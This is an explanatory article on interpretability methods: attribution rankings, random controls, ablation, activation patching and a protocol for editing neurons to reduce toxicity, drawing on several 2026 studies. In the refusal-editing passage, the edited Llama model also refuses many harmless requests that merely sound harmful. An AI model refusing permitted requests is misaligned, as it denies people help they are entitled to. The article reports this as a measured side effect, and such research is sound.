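Researchers sometimes trust a ranking because it hardly changes when they repeat it on other examples. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reproducible rankings also identify the parts of a model that matter. They ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row computes one number, and zeroed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked 30 per cent. If a ranking reflects importance, removing the lowest rows should do little damage and removing the highest should do a lot.

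They compared seven rankings, two of which (random order and weight size) used no example texts. The table gives results for the other five on Llama-3.1-8B. Reproducibility is the rank correlation between the ranking based on 8 texts and the ranking based on 128.

| Ranking method | Reproducibility | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
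| Wanda (weights × size of inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Last two methods combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. Relevance propagation passes credit for the output backwards through the layers. Both use the model's output, and they were much better than mean activation and Wanda at finding rows that could be removed with little harm to the model. Mean activation and Wanda had the most reproducible rankings, but removing the rows they ranked lowest destroyed the model's performance.

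A few texts are enough to estimate a row's mean activation precisely, whether or not the row matters. AUC likewise becomes highly reproducible with enough examples. The study therefore shows that a stable AUC ranking is not evidence of causal relevance. It doesn't show how well AUC would have done, because none of the seven rankings used AUC or any other measure of separability, and mean activation ignores labels.

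### Showing that the effect is specific

To rule out general damage to the network, researchers can run a matched random control, measure the edit's effect on other tasks and test whether the output is still coherent.

For the random control, it helps to draw many groups, because a single group can't show how much the effect varies by chance. If k of B random groups have an effect at least as large as the selected group's, the p-value is

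p = (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1)

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small shows how a result can pass this check and still not be specific. The model had to complete repeated word lists, such as "apple river chair stone. apple river chair", where the right answer is "stone". Huang ablated each of the 144 heads on 100 lists, picked the five with the largest effects and tested them on 100 other lists.

Ablating one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, enough to cut a probability of 60 per cent to about 40 per cent. Ablating a random head lowered it by an average of 0.029 nats, or 0.051 when the random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. None of 1,000 random groups matched the selected heads' effect, so p was about 0.001.

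Huang then tested the same heads on addition problems. Ablating a selected head also lowered the log-probability of the right sum, by about 0.27 nats, which was 0.139 nats less than the effect on copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random groups had at least as large a gap between the tasks (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274.

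The selected heads in GPT-2 clearly affect copying, but the experiment doesn't establish that the effect is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads did pass the specificity test. A task that GPT-2 can do would be a better comparison than addition, because GPT-2 got every sum wrong.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with simulated robots. They selected SAE latents whose activity changed at key moments in a task, such as grasping an object. In OpenVLA, another robot model, zeroing one selected latent at a time reduced the average success rate from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent. With random latents, the rate was 68.7 per cent.

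They then zeroed latents on the task used to select them and on a different task. Success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In π0.5, partly suppressing the selected latents reduced success by 24.0 points on the original task and 26.9 on the other. The latents probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

The random latents in this study were not matched to the selected ones for activity, so zeroing them may have been a smaller edit. In a separate test with a milder edit, Jin and colleagues compared edits of equal size. Suppressing a selected latent in π0.5 reduced success from 99 to 77 per cent, while an edit along a random direction reduced it to 89 per cent. In OpenVLA, neither edit had a clear effect. The size of the edit may therefore explain some of the difference between selected and random latents in the main experiment.

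Selection was not always the best way to find a useful latent. Amplifying one π0.5 latent from the random group made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average while still completing the task in all 30 trials.

Eswar and colleagues' work on refusals shows why output checks matter even when an edit easily beats random controls. They looked for rows that make Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, using relevance propagation to find those that favoured openings such as "Sure" over "I must decline". They zeroed these rows. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer.

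With the selected rows zeroed, the model refused 81 per cent of hateful requests, compared with 27 per cent for the control. For harmful medical requests, the figures were 77 and 0.3 per cent. But the medical edit zeroed about 10 per cent of the rows, and the model could no longer solve school-level maths problems. Even the edits for hate and crime, which zeroed fewer rows, reduced accuracy on those problems by 22 to 34 points. The model also refused many more harmless requests that sounded harmful. The choice of rows mattered, but the edits changed much more than the model's response to harmful requests.

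### Showing that a component is necessary

Activation patching can test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour or sufficient to restore it. To test necessity, researchers replace the component's activation in a normal run with its activation from a corrupted prompt and check whether the behaviour breaks. The reverse patch, from a normal run into a corrupted one, tests sufficiency by showing whether the behaviour returns.

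Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. If both words in the prompt are replaced at random, restoring the neuron recovers the behaviour. Restoring only the head does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", so a researcher who tested only for restoration would miss the head.

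Redundant components have the opposite pattern, so a researcher who tested only for damage would miss them. Some models also have backup heads, which become active when an ablation disrupts the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 1.0 to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 0.3.

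An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. Other components may compensate for its loss, the examples may not require it, or there may be too few examples to detect a modest effect. The output measure may also be too coarse. Huang points out that GPT-2's accuracy could not fall on addition, where it was already zero, and that its 99.5 per cent accuracy on copying could hide a loss of confidence. Measuring log-probability avoids both problems. To argue that a component has little effect, a researcher should ablate it together with possible substitutes, test whether restoring the component helps, and report how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

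### How much of a group matters?

Editing a whole group of neurons, as AurA does, doesn't show how many of them matter. In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

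Yavuz used three small language models and questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons by their estimated and measured effects, then replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, whereas replacing the activations of random groups of neurons never did.

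Changing the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was initially less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

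When editing either of two separate subsets can change the model's answer, neither subset is necessary for changing it. But the model may well rely on both to produce its original answer, since editing either one is enough to lose that answer.

Eswar and colleagues found even more redundancy in their refusal experiments. The top rows from integrated gradients and relevance propagation overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, yet zeroing either set made the model refuse more. They therefore don't claim that the rows they found are necessary or unique.

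### Edits that create abnormal activations

Setting a component's output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If the behaviour then fails, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the loss of the information the component carried.

Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on choosing the right capital city from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. The reduction was almost as large on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked important for recalling capitals.

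But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. The model needed the neurons to have roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital. Their activations resemble the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied, which the model needed even though they hardly varied.

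Anyone who claims that a component is necessary should specify what they replaced it with. Setting its activation to zero tests whether the network needs the component's usual level of activity. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value from another relevant prompt, is a better test of whether the network needs the information that varies between prompts.

The choice of replacement also matters for claims about a single prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue that saying a component was necessary for a particular answer requires assumptions about what stays fixed. Researchers can rerun exactly the same prompt with the edit, which makes the question easier for neural networks than it usually is in other sciences. But the result may still depend on whether the edit replaces the component's value with zero, an average or its value from another prompt.

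### Showing that a component is the mechanism

A claim about mechanism describes what information a component carries and how the network uses it. Researchers can show that one component acts through another by using path patching, which lets the edited activation reach only one later component. In the Nobel example, this could confirm that the head affects the answer by supplying "Nobel" to the neuron.

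It is harder to show that a component carries the proposed information. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that the control must target the variable in the claim. Suppose the claim is that a head carries an instruction to add. Ablating random heads for comparison shows whether this head matters more than others, but not whether it carries that instruction. A more direct test is to copy the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem and see whether the model adds.

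In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran this kind of test on three language models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads damaged answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times much more than answers to other questions. Probes could read information about the task from the heads. When Quirke ablated the most important head, restoring its normal activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

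Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats. It rose more, by 1.338 nats, when the activation came from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction. The head therefore seems to have carried general context from the prompt, not the operation.

None of the eight heads or groups of heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred the operation. The test may not be sensitive enough to detect such information, so these failures don't prove that the heads lack it. A direction known to represent a task raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but it failed the harder test that the heads faced, which was to override an explicit instruction to do something else.

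Calling something *the* mechanism also requires ruling out alternatives. Different neurons or rows can often produce the same change, so a successful intervention usually supports a weaker claim, such as that a component contributes to the behaviour on the tested prompts.

### A protocol for going from AUC to an intervention

AUC can still be useful for the first stage of a search. Suppose a researcher wants to make a language model with 100,000 neurons less toxic. Before looking at any results, the researcher decides what edit to make, how to measure toxicity and which side effects to check. In this example, the edit replaces each selected neuron's activation with that neuron's average activation on harmless text. The researcher also splits the data into two halves, keeping related texts together so that near-copies don't end up in both.

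1. **Screen by AUC on the first half.** With 500 toxic and 500 harmless texts, the best of 100,000 uninformative neurons should reach an AUC of about 0.58 by chance. The researcher keeps neurons above 0.60 or below 0.40.
2. **Rank the survivors by attribution.** Still on the first half, the researcher estimates how much the planned edit to each neuron would change the model's preference for toxic replies over harmless ones. Real interventions on the highest-ranked neurons then check the estimates, and the researcher keeps 50 that reduce the preference. Testing a few random groups of low-ranked neurons, as *AtP* recommends for attribution patching, helps to show whether the ranking missed anything important.
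3. **Intervene on the second half.** The researcher edits the 50 neurons together while the model answers 1,000 new prompts. The main control makes equally large edits to 200 random groups with similar layers and activity. Another control uses neurons with equally high AUCs but low attributions.
4. **Report effect sizes.** The report gives the change in toxicity with its uncertainty, the results for both controls and the side effects.

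The AUC screen saves little computing time, because one backward pass per prompt gives attributions for all the neurons. The screen makes sense if the researcher wants neurons that both detect toxicity and affect it. If the only aim is to reduce toxicity, skipping the screen may be better, because it would discard any neuron that affects the output without separating the texts.

The results might look like this invented example.

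| Edit | Toxic replies (%) | Perplexity | General questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |
| 50 selected neurons | 12.0 | 8.2 | 59.5 |
| 50 neurons with high AUCs but low attributions | 18.5 | 8.1 | 59.8 |
| 50 random neurons (average of 200 groups) | 19.5 | 8.1 | 59.7 |

Editing the selected neurons reduces toxic replies by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 11. That reduction is 7.5 points larger than the average from editing random groups. If none of the 200 random groups has as large an effect, p is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.005. Editing neurons with high AUCs but low attributions reduces toxic replies by only 1 point more than editing random ones, so in this example a high AUC alone is a poor guide to which neurons to edit.

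The researcher could then say that this edit makes the model less toxic on similar prompts, with little damage to its other abilities. If they change the selection after seeing these results, they would need to test the new version on a third set of prompts. To find out whether all 50 neurons contribute, they would have to test smaller groups, as Yavuz did.
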